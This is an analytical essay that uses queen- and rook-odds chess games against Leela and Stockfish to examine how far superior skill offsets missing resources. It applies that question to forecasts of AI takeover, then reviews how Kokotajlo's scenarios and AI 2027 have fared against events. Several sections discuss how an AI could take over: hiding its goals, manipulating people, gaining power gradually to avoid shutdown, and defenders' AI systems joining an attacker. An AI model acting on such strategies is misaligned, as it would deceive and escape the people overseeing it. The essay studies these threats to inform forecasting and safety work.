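The tournament post also revises the piece values for the starting position, counting the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1. A knight is worth about 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8. These values fit titotal's results much better than the usual ones because two bishops total 7, which is close to the queen and far above the rook.

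### Queen odds and the 2026 challenge

When it starts without its queen, the chess engine Leela is no longer the favourite against the best players, but it beats most others in fast games. By late 2025, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated that a player close to international master level would score about even against it in blitz. Nakamura drew a match against it in bullet, which is faster than blitz. Kaufman, who is 78, generally loses to it in blitz but wins when he has more time.

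By the same calculation, Stockfish played titotal at a rating of only about 720, because losing nine games in ten to someone rated 1100 implies a gap of about 380 points. Engines playing without a queen thus went from beginner level to nearly master level. The speed of the games explains some of the difference, but both programs were already far stronger than any human with equal pieces. The extra strength came from training for the handicap and expecting human mistakes.

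In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a series of 30 blitz games in which Leela played without its queen and the player without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, at three minutes each. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, but several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is over 2700, was the only player to score even or better at that speed. He lost on the first day but eventually won the prize with a total score of 20–14.

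Xiong said that playing many very fast games against the queen-odds program had helped. So the weaker side can also learn if it gets to play often enough. Kaufman opened another challenge on 21 March, in which Leela starts without its two knights, and expected that winning would again take a player of about Xiong's level.

### Fast games and stubborn losers

Nearly all of these results come from people who built or run the programs, although the games are public. The bigger problem is which players take part and how fast the games are.

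Whittington, who has written chess programs since 1980, objected in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that blitz proves nothing because players can far too easily overlook something simple. Whittington wanted games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replied that few titled players would play long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in them. He agreed that Leela's performance would be several hundred points lower at long time limits.

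Leela plays quickly whatever the time limit, so extra time helps only its human opponent. At rook odds, its performance rating was 2909 in blitz against grandmasters from the top fifty and 2321 in the classical games in Jerusalem. The tournament post concludes that the slower speed helps people by about 600 points. But the blitz opponents had an average rating of 2714, more than 500 points higher than in Jerusalem, and Leela's performance rating tends to rise with the strength of its opponents, which may explain part of the difference.

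Records of ordinary online games have other biases. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts games by handicap, speed and the human player's rating, and its author suspects that the results make Leela look stronger than it is. People who start winning get bored and stop, or move to a smaller handicap, while people who keep losing stay interested. Players also tend to copy Leela's fast pace, and a reader adds that they may resign too soon because they can always play Leela again.

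This can greatly distort the figures. Suppose that, of 200 equally rated players, half would win 70% of their games and stop after five, and half would win 20% and play 20 each. The average player wins 45% of the time, but the first group wins 350 of its 500 games and the second wins 400 of its 2,000, so people win only 30% of the recorded games. In one of the author's graphs, one user who had played more than a thousand games caused a spike.

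The Jerusalem result avoids most of these problems because the organizers chose the number of games, the players had plenty of time, and they had money at stake. It is also the least dramatic of the rook-odds results, but it still contradicts what most strong players would have said a few years earlier.

### When the exchange rate is a guess

Looking back in December 2025 on two years of odds games, the Leela Chess Zero team doubted that anyone involved at the start had imagined "crushing Grandmasters by significant margins in Rapid at rook odds". These people knew engines well. Nakamura misjudged the rook match even though he had already played the knight-odds version.

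The forecasters only had to predict the outcome, not individual moves, which is supposed to be easy. They also knew roughly how strong both sides were with equal pieces. Their forecasts were wrong because they had to guess how much skill a rook was worth, which nobody had yet tried hard to find out.

Forecasts of AI takeover also depend on how far skill can make up for a shortage of resources. Miles's argument assumes that a superintelligence's skill would outweigh any shortage, while someone who replies that people have all the armies assumes the opposite. Nobody has measured this trade-off for a conflict between people and AI systems, and it may not be possible to count armies and computers like chess pieces.

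Odds games also give one-sided evidence. An engine that wins without a rook shows that the handicap can be overcome, but if an engine loses without a queen, a better one may still win. titotal's defeat of Stockfish therefore could not show that a queen would be enough against a program designed for odds games. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that Leela, which learned from the mistakes of people in general, could be improved further if a future version studied the past games of its particular opponent.

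Skill can make up for only so many missing pieces. A player with only a king can't checkmate anyone, and Leela starts losing to beginners long before that point. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess and had lost several times to Leela when it started without its queen. When Leela started without both bishops and both knights, the same reader managed a stalemate and then a win within about nine games. So titotal's claim that some disadvantages are too great for any amount of intelligence to overcome is right about chess. But a forecaster who knows only that such a limit exists can't tell which side of it humanity would be on.

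### Trading pieces

titotal won by following a simple plan: protect everything, avoid complications and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, titotal started queen-odds games with 39 points of pieces and pawns against Stockfish's 30, an advantage of 30%. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, the count would be 27 to 18, an advantage of 50%. Stockfish would also have fewer pieces left with which to set traps.

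This counts as an outline because a weak player can write it down before the game, follow it without guessing any of the engine's moves, and check along the way whether it is working. The near-beginner who beat Leela followed the same approach. Once Leela had only a king and a rook left, it had so few moves that the player could check each one for danger before moving. The players who won in Jerusalem also did so by simplifying into endgames where their extra pieces decided the result.

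The stronger player can also see that its opponent wants to trade pieces. Kaufman explains in the thread about Nakamura's match that a side with fewer pieces should avoid even exchanges, since it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. Leela avoids them, and M ANSARI, who watched the match, noticed how much this frustrated Nakamura. M ANSARI recommends giving up some material to force exchanges, for example a rook for a bishop, or even the queen for less than it is worth if the resulting position is simple and still winning. Few players would consider such moves in an ordinary game. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela often kept the position closed so that its opponents couldn't make progress without giving something back, and it took them more than 70 moves on average to beat it.

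Some players settled for a draw. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, an amateur rated about 2080 on Lichess, played 14 blitz games with an extra rook, drawing five and losing nine. In some of the draws, he locked the pawns together and moved his king back and forth between two squares until the game was drawn by repetition. People resisting a takeover might also be content with a draw, but no repetition rule would end the contest, so the AI could keep looking for a way to win.

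## How far the world resembles a chessboard

All the chess results, including those from odds games, come from contests with fixed rules. Both players see the whole board, chance plays no part, no third player can join, and a clock shows when the game has begun. A struggle between people and an AI system would have none of these features. Most of the differences make the winner harder to forecast, but several make it easier to say roughly what a takeover would require.

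### Rules that nobody fully knows

Arbital calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" in a domain when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so can't say precisely what it can and can't do. This is most likely in a rich domain. According to *Rich domain*, a domain is rich, relative to our intelligence, if it is too large and irregular for us to find all the best strategies, and if what we know about how it works doesn't let us easily rule things out.

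Chess is too large to search exhaustively, but its rules still let us exclude some outcomes. A novice facing Stockfish can be certain that a bishop on a white square will never reach a black one. *Rich domain* puts the purely logical games of noughts and crosses, chess and Go at the narrow end of a spectrum, followed by noughts and crosses in the real world, the human brain, the internet and the world as a whole. Two sensible players of the logical version of noughts and crosses always draw, but Arbital points out that in the real world, a program that found a way onto the internet could offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

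An agent doesn't have to be clever to surprise people in this way. *Rich domain* mentions an evolutionary algorithm, a program that tries variations and keeps those that work best. The algorithm produced a clock circuit by arranging transistors into a radio, without any built-in concept of a radio. So unforeseeable methods are no evidence that an agent would win.

Yudkowsky's air conditioner example illustrates a stronger kind of uncontainability. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house could understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces. They wouldn't recognize a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because it relies on facts about pressure and temperature that nobody knew then. They could have listed every cooling method they could think of and still have missed the air conditioner.

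An outline of a takeover could have the same gap, and its author would have no way of noticing. The effect on forecasts of who would win is less clear. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* suggests that when we don't know all the rules, we can't readily set a low limit on what an agent could achieve, just as people in the 10th century couldn't have set one on the technology of the 20th. That is a good reason not to be sure that people would win, but it doesn't show that the AI would, because we still wouldn't know the least it could achieve.

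The sender in the example also has the advantage of already having a working air conditioner. A superintelligence would start with what people know and have to discover the rest. In mathematics it could do this by thinking, but in most sciences it would need experiments, which take time and equipment and which people might notice.

### What physics rules out

Today's forecasters know far more about nature's rules than anyone did in the 11th century. Physicists have very thoroughly tested the laws that govern ordinary matter, and a superior planner would have to obey them too. It could not run a data centre without electricity, for example. Even a medieval thinker could have guessed one limit on air conditioners, which is that the heat they remove must go somewhere.

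Physical limits help us predict the outline of a takeover without guessing the AI's strategy. AI systems need chips, power and cooling, so in any lasting takeover they must either secure these for themselves or get people to keep supplying them.

Physical limits are little help in forecasting who would win, because an AI could seize power without breaking any law of nature. Arbital also counts human psychology as a rich domain, and physics puts almost no useful limit on what one person can talk another into. If an AI did win by a method nobody had thought of, the method would more likely involve people or software than a new physical force.

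### Hidden information

Chess players can hide their intentions but not their pieces. In a conflict with an AI, each side could hide much more. The AI might conceal its goals and capabilities, which would make it hard for a forecaster to tell even which side is stronger.

People can also keep secret which computers they monitor, and they can set traps that look like weaknesses. Suppose a plan depends on five apparent weaknesses, and each has a one in five chance of being a trap. If the AI can't tell which are traps, its chance of avoiding them all is 0.8^5, or about 33%, however well it plans. A more skilled AI could gather more clues, but it couldn't work out by reasoning alone a choice that someone made by rolling a die and kept secret.

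Hidden information therefore makes outcome forecasts less certain in both directions. It also makes the concealment stage of a takeover outline more credible, since an AI with unwelcome aims would have an obvious reason to hide them. But an AI that hides its aims successfully looks the same from outside as one with nothing to hide, so that stage is very hard to check.

### Chance

Chance helps the weaker side, but it helps less when the outcome depends on many separate contests. Suppose the stronger side has a 55% chance of winning each one. If a single contest settles everything, the weaker side has a 45% chance. If the winner is whoever takes more of 101 contests, the weaker side's chance falls to about 16%, and with 1,001 contests it is about 0.1%.

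A superior planner that understood this would prefer collecting many small advantages to risking everything on one gamble. That is a reason to think scenarios in which AI systems gain power gradually are more plausible. But the arithmetic applies only if a side can lose a contest and carry on. If each of 200 small steps carried a 1% risk that people would find the AI and shut it down for good, it would get through all of them only 13% of the time.

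### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a large error in predicting the future. The researcher Jeffrey Heninger has used chaos to argue that even a superintelligence would be far from omniscient, because in some domains nobody can predict very well.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out an example. Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, and a ball bounces between them. If the ball arrives slightly to one side of where the forecaster expected, it strikes the curved edge at a slightly different angle. The bounce doubles that difference in angle, and the error widens as the ball crosses to the next disk. If R is the radius of each disk and L is the gap between disks, then:

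error after a bounce ≥ (2L / R) × error before it

With a radius of 2 cm and a gap of 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. Suppose the forecaster knows the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres. After 12 bounces the error is:

5^12 × 10^−10 metres ≈ 2.4 cm

That is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better by measuring more finely.

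The formula also shows that measuring more precisely helps a forecaster only a little. Someone who can measure to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of the ball after four bounces, and measuring a million times more precisely adds only eight bounces. Chess doesn't have this problem, because a knight's position on the board is exact, so there is no small error to grow.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) contrasts chess, which can be played far better than any human plays it, with pinball, where planning many bounces ahead is impossible for anyone. The weather resembles pinball because nobody can predict it in detail more than about ten days ahead, although averages from past years are still useful beyond that.

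Forecasters can use this to discard one kind of takeover story. In one that AI Impacts describes, a locked-up AI says something to its keeper, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone, and a long chain of consequences ends in the machines that kill everyone. To plan this, the AI would have to foresee every link, and some links would be chaotic.

AI Impacts also thinks people may be harder to manipulate than many fear. Parts of the brain behave chaotically, and prediction errors grow in less than a second, so an AI probably couldn't find the perfect words by simulating someone. This is only mildly reassuring, because swindlers manage without simulating their victims' brains, by relying on what usually works and adjusting when it doesn't.

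### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger anticipates the objection that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They keep it away from the part of the table where nobody can predict its path. The calculation is correct, but it applies to a ball that nobody touches, so it doesn't limit how many points a player can score.

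A player who could also correct the ball's course would not need to predict its whole path, just as the thermostat needs no weather forecast. If the player could measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it back on course after every bounce, the error from a head-on hit would grow to only about half a millimetre before the next correction, so the ball could still go where the player wanted after a thousand bounces.

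A planner that relies on steering has to keep watching and acting. AI Impacts notes that people can influence the weather by seeding clouds, but that controlling it would take new adjustments every day. If the planner loses contact for long enough, events drift away from its plan. Frequent action also makes a secret planner easier to notice. In politics or war, unlike in pinball, other people are also steering, often in the opposite direction.

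Chaos therefore makes a takeover scenario less credible if the AI sets off a long chain of events and then waits, because it could not recover from surprises. It could recover if it kept control of things it could observe and adjust, such as computers, money and people who took its instructions. For forecasts of who would win, chaos reduces the advantage of being cleverer but doesn't remove it, since the cleverer side may also be better at adjusting its plans as events unfold.

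### Engineers and chief executives

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argued in 2022 that AI would have no decisive advantage in long-range strategy. They accepted that AI would surpass people in many fields, and even that someone might build an AI with long-term goals of its own. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The further ahead anyone tries to predict, the more uncertainty there is that no amount of thought can remove.
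2. Beyond some point, a sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb.
3. Extra intelligence is therefore worth less for strategies that unfold over years than for work that people can judge as soon as it is finished, such as a program or the design of a bridge.
4. People will have AI systems to do this shorter work for them.
5. So a malicious AI with long-term plans would face people who had powerful AI tools, and it would not have an overwhelming advantage over them.

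Barak and Edelman imagine two rival firms. One has a human CEO with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. They doubt that the all-AI firm would win easily. An AI engineer might be far better than a human one, but they expect an AI CEO to have a much smaller advantage, if any.

Barak and Edelman's evidence includes test scores that the Swedish army collected from recruits. Men who became doctors averaged 7.4 and economists 7.0, while chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and mayors 6.2. Those chief executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that leaders don't come from the top 0.1% of scorers, as they would if this kind of intelligence were the key to leadership.

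Another explanation, from AI Impacts, is that leaders also need qualities such as charisma. If few people have both great charisma and the highest scores, firms will choose leaders with somewhat lower scores even though intelligence helps. The averages also differ by little more than one step on the army's scale, so they can't show what a mind far outside the human range could do.

An AI needs only one long plan that works, as one reader of the essay objected, but it also has to know which plan that is. Another reader pointed out that scientists make long plans too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, and at first nobody could tell whether the outline would be useful.

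Barak and Edelman also expected long-range strategy to be hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying things and receiving a reward when it succeeds. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a system that needs 500 steps to earn a reward will succeed less than 1% of the time. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but nobody can do that with a war or an election.

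When the essay was written, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. It has since produced large gains in mathematics and coding, so the essay is out of date on this point. Its larger claim depends on how well AI systems can now forecast and complete long tasks, and researchers now measure both.

### AI forecasters and the best human ones

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

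In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison. It points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working mostly alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also suspects that AI systems copy the markets. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the researchers had shown it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the test's 527 forecasters, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market price.

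The forecasting site Metaculus runs a separate contest with up-to-date human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of a team of the best AI forecasters against a team of professionals. A score of zero would mean that the two did equally well:

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
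| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they come close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

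We can't yet tell from these results whether Barak and Edelman are right. If forecasting has a low ceiling, AI systems should level off near the best humans; otherwise, they should pull ahead, as chess engines did. The AI systems closed nearly all of a large gap within about a year, but we need results from later seasons to know whether they will stop there.

A planner also needs conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if it took a particular action. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute believe that AI is still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

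Even a good conditional forecast may not show what causes what. A party might be more likely to win an election when the economy is already doing badly, so its victory could predict a recession without causing one. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilizations, to test whether AI systems can tell causes from mere predictors. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

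None of these tests closely resembles a takeover. In the tournaments, the forecasters don't influence the events, and nobody involved in the events is trying to deceive them. AI progress has also been unusually hard to predict. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. For example, he says that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year.

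### Long tasks

The research organization METR measures AI systems by their 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this horizon had been doubling every four months, and METR's latest results show that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

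Progress is much less impressive on work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 completed some software tasks that no earlier public model METR had tested could do, but chose poor measures of success to focus on in a more open-ended project. METR (2026) found that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better at tasks whose results are easy to check, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

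Results from ordinary workplaces show a similar gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research institute Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times the length observed at OpenAI and 41 times the length observed at Google.

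Some increases in task length are also harder to achieve than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This pattern fits Barak and Edelman's picture well, since AI systems are currently much better engineers than strategists. But a weakness in current models isn't a permanent limit. Chess programs were also weak at long-range planning for decades. A takeover might take months or years, with opponents who respond and no second attempt, and nobody has tested AI systems on anything like that. The evidence is a good reason to doubt that today's models could manage a takeover, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a superintelligence could, since it would by definition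 be better than people at judgment too.

### Many players

Chess has two players, and one's gain is always the other's loss. The world has many governments, companies and criminal groups, and probably many AI systems with different aims, any of which might help or hinder a takeover. Barak and Edelman regard the number of players as a major source of unpredictability. AI Impacts makes a similar point about financial markets, where people who spot a pattern trade on it until it disappears. A method that a planner relies on could likewise stop working once others notice it and respond.

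With more players, it becomes harder to predict which one will win. If there is a 20% chance that one of five equally capable AI systems takes over, each has only a 4% chance. The chance that *some* AI takes over isn't divided in this way. Extra players could raise or lower it, depending on whether they would unite against an AI that was getting ahead or try to use it against one another.

Some outlines become more credible when there are many players. An outline that needs one particular company to hand its decisions to AI fails if that company refuses. But a single refusal makes little difference if any company could fill that role and those that hand over their decisions gain an advantage.

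### A start that nobody announces

If White could make four moves in a row at the start of a game, even a beginner could checkmate the world champion. The champion's skill would be useless because the champion would never get to move. An AI might similarly gain a large advantage before anyone realized a contest had begun.

For this reason, a forecaster who compares only the two sides' abilities and resources may be too optimistic about humanity's chances. Governments' armies and factories help little until someone decides to use them. But people also get some free moves, because they build the AI, choose what it can reach, and can study it before they release it. A weaker system might also try to take over first and fail, which would alert everyone to the contest.

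The early stages of a takeover could look like ordinary business, with companies buying more computers and giving AI systems more work. A scenario that begins this way is easy to believe, but the same events would happen if no takeover were coming, so they are only weak evidence that one is coming.

### Defenders who have AI of their own

Barak and Edelman suggest that people could use AI to write software with a mathematical proof that it is secure. AI is well suited to this because a computer can check the proof. But an attacker can also check whether a break-in has worked, so a hostile AI would also be well suited to finding flaws in software that nobody has replaced yet.

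Barak and Edelman's own essay contains a less encouraging example from chess. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman could find no major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the person no longer added anything. If strategy in the world is like chess in this way, human leaders with AI advisers would eventually do better by obeying those advisers, which would mean giving up the control they were trying to keep.

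AI Impacts doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because many of the things people do badly are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence helps somewhat even in chaotic situations. On this view, Barak and Edelman have shown that the gap between the two sides may be smaller than it seems, but not that it is close to zero.

The defenders' AI also has to be on their side. Suppose people have an 80% chance of stopping a takeover if their own AI systems are loyal and a 10% chance if those systems help the attacker. If there is a 70% chance that they are loyal, people's overall chance is:

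0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59%

These numbers are invented, but they show that the outcome can depend more on whether the defenders' AI is loyal than on how clever the attacker is. An outline that pits one rogue system against unaided humans leaves this out. To be credible, it has to explain why the other AI systems didn't stop the takeover, whether because they were too weak, nobody used them in time, or they joined in.

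## How published AI scenarios have fared against events

A few people have published scenarios for AI's future with specific dates, and some of those dates have passed. The two best known come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project. He wrote one alone in 2021, and in 2025 he led the team that wrote *AI 2027*. Only *AI 2027* includes a takeover, and its date is still in the future, so for now we can check only how well he and his colleagues foresaw the years leading up to it.

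### A history of 2026 written in 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Kokotajlo (2021) tried to write the most realistic detailed history he could of the next five years in *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote an account of 2022, assumed it was true, used it to write 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He worked forwards because he thought most authors choose an ending and then arrange events to reach it, which isn't how real events come about. He expected the world to diverge quickly from his account.

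*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) checks 35 of Daniel Kokotajlo's claims about 2022 to 2024. Its author judged 19 fully right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. (These totals come from adding the post's yearly figures. Its summary row gives eight and six for the last two.) Seven of the nine claims about 2022 were fully right, but only seven of the 16 about 2024 were. The grades are rough because the author spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. The author also changed several after hearing from Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

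Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay again with Kokotajlo himself. These are some of the claims that the two reviews cover:

| Claim | Year in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue covers the cost of training within about a year | 2023 | Right |
| The largest training run takes about 5 × 10^25 operations | 2024 | Close: Grok-2 took about 3 × 10^25 |
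| No model is much bigger than the previous year's | 2024 | The reviewers disagree |
| The US and China fight over chip restrictions | 2024 | Happened in 2022 |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Wrong: the shortage got worse |
| Excitement about chatbots begins to fade | 2024 | Wrong |
| AI propaganda helps split the internet into ideological camps | 2024–2026 | Mostly wrong |
| Language models become agents by learning games such as Diplomacy | 2025 | Agents arrived by a different route |
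| Useful AI assistants arrive | 2026 | Right |

The row about Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, is the most relevant to takeover outlines because the forecast was right about the stage AI would reach but wrong about how it would get there. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that language models would turn into agents that browse the web and work for long periods, and he got the year right. But he expected developers to train the models on games, and they trained them on coding, mathematics and web research instead.

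Kokotajlo told Collier that he had asked what engineers would obviously try next with the technology they had. A program that predicts text can become a chatbot, a chatbot can write notes to itself before answering, and several such programs can then check one another's work. He also thinks he was lucky to get the exact years right.

His predictions about how society would respond were less accurate. He expected technology companies and political movements to use AI for propaganda and censorship until liberals and conservatives were using entirely separate technology. He now says he was probably wrong, but he isn't sure even though the date has passed, because people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

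Kokotajlo's success rate of 19 in 35, or 54%, means little without a comparison. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades all its own predictions, counts 33 full hits among 69 forecasts, or 48%. Those forecasts were for only one year ahead, while Kokotajlo's were for up to three. But he also included easy claims, such as that "the hype is building" in 2022, so the two rates don't show who was the better forecaster.

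### How *AI 2027* came about

In *50* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland says the team wrote *AI 2027* because many people said that AI might take over, but few had worked through what that would look like. A concrete scenario, he says, would give critics something to disagree with, help people who found it plausible decide what to prioritize, and reach readers who would never finish an abstract argument.

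Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined in mid-2024, Romeo Dean worked on computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

The authors tried to choose the outcomes they thought most likely for their most important claims, such as when AI would automate research and whether it would share human goals. They filled in the rest with details they knew were improbable. Lifland recalls giving the specific goals of the story's AI systems a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

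Choosing the most likely event at every step would also have made the story less realistic. Lifland imagines an astonishing event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. In any given month, the best guess is that it won't happen. But over two years, the chance that it happens at least once is:

1 − 0.97^24 ≈ 52%

A writer who always chooses the most likely events for the next month will produce a story with too few surprises. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* may still have this problem, though more surprises would have given critics more improbable details to attack.

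In the story, AI systems speed up AI research through 2026 and come close to automating all coding in early 2027. China steals the leading American company's model. The systems keep improving themselves and reach superintelligence within about a year, while their goals drift from what their makers intended. Researchers notice warning signs, someone leaks them to the press, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

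In the ending where the race continues, the AI systems train their successors to share their own goals. Governments and companies come to depend on the AIs, which build a robot economy. By 2030 the AIs control nearly everything, and they kill almost all humans. In the other ending, the company pauses briefly and switches to a safer kind of AI, and by luck this works.

The authors wanted a happier ending that relied less on luck, but couldn't write one they believed. If solving alignment took years, the story needed governments to cooperate in ways the authors found unrealistic. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, recommends testing policies this way, by trying to write a plausible story in which they help. If nobody can, the policy may have a flaw, or the writers may just lack imagination. A failed attempt is therefore a reason to look harder at the policy, but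 doesn't refute it.

### Running at three-quarters speed

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared the scenario's first nine months with actual events. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast real progress was relative to the scenario. Overall, they put it at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The scenario's individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%. It predicted annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was two months at most.

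The 65% figure depends on how they combined the results. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A simple average of the 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on schedule, but admitted that one long passage was already true when they published it.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, found that nearly everything the scenario placed in August 2025 had happened by the end of September. Its author called this a delay of weeks. A reader pointed out that the scenario had appeared only in April, so a one-month delay after four months meant events were running 20–25% slower than predicted. If that rate held, an event predicted four years ahead would come about a year late.

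In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to 70–90% of the story's pace. Some of this rise may have come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, on which progress had been slow. The team thought the story's account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was very accurate. The next part, "China Wakes Up", seemed wrong to them. They had expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects and make computing power a priority, but they saw no sign that it had.

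A speed estimate is useful only if events are following the scenario's course. Slow progress can always be described as the same scenario at a lower speed, and the authors have to judge for themselves when the world has taken a different course. For example, if China's government has not done what they expected, they have to decide whether it is late or might never do it.

*AI 2027* reaches superintelligence quickly because AI speeds up AI research, so its later dates depend most on the size of that speedup, which is one of the hardest quantities to measure. According to the AI Futures Project, a METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought its method underestimated the effect. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of four times in an internal survey, and Kokotajlo estimates two.

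The authors moved their expected dates later during 2025, and then the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Staff at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had studied the original models and expected slower progress. FutureSearch (2026) writes that the scenario felt far-fetched to them at the time, but that a year later they found many of its specific predictions "scarily close" to reality.

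### A curve that reaches infinity

*AI 2027* came with a statistical model of when AI would surpass the best human programmers. The blogger and computational physicist titotal (2025) argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the model had little support from either theory or data.

The model extended METR's time horizons, but used the task length at which AI systems succeed 80% of the time, not 50%. This was 15 minutes at the start of the forecast. In one version, to which the authors gave a weight of about 40%, the length first doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is:

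4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

In less than four years, under the model, AI can complete tasks of any length. titotal pointed out that the starting task length doesn't affect this date. If AI could manage only one-nanosecond tasks in 2025, the curve would still reach infinity in the same month.

titotal also drew two curves that fitted METR's past data almost equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a task length of only a few months at that date. With other assumptions about which data to trust, titotal could make superhuman programmers arrive within a year, in ten years or never.

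Another complaint was that a graph the authors had shared publicly didn't come from their model. Lifland agreed that it misrepresented the model. When the authors later graded their predictions, real progress on METR's measure was at 104% of the pace of a typical model run that matched the story, but only 66% of the pace on the published graph. The prediction therefore either succeeded or clearly missed, depending on which curve readers take it to be.

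The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) reports that fixing one bug delayed the model's median date for superhuman programmers by nine months. Fixing all the errors that titotal and another critic had found, along with a few the project found itself, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of superhuman programmers by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The project paid titotal $500 for finding errors.

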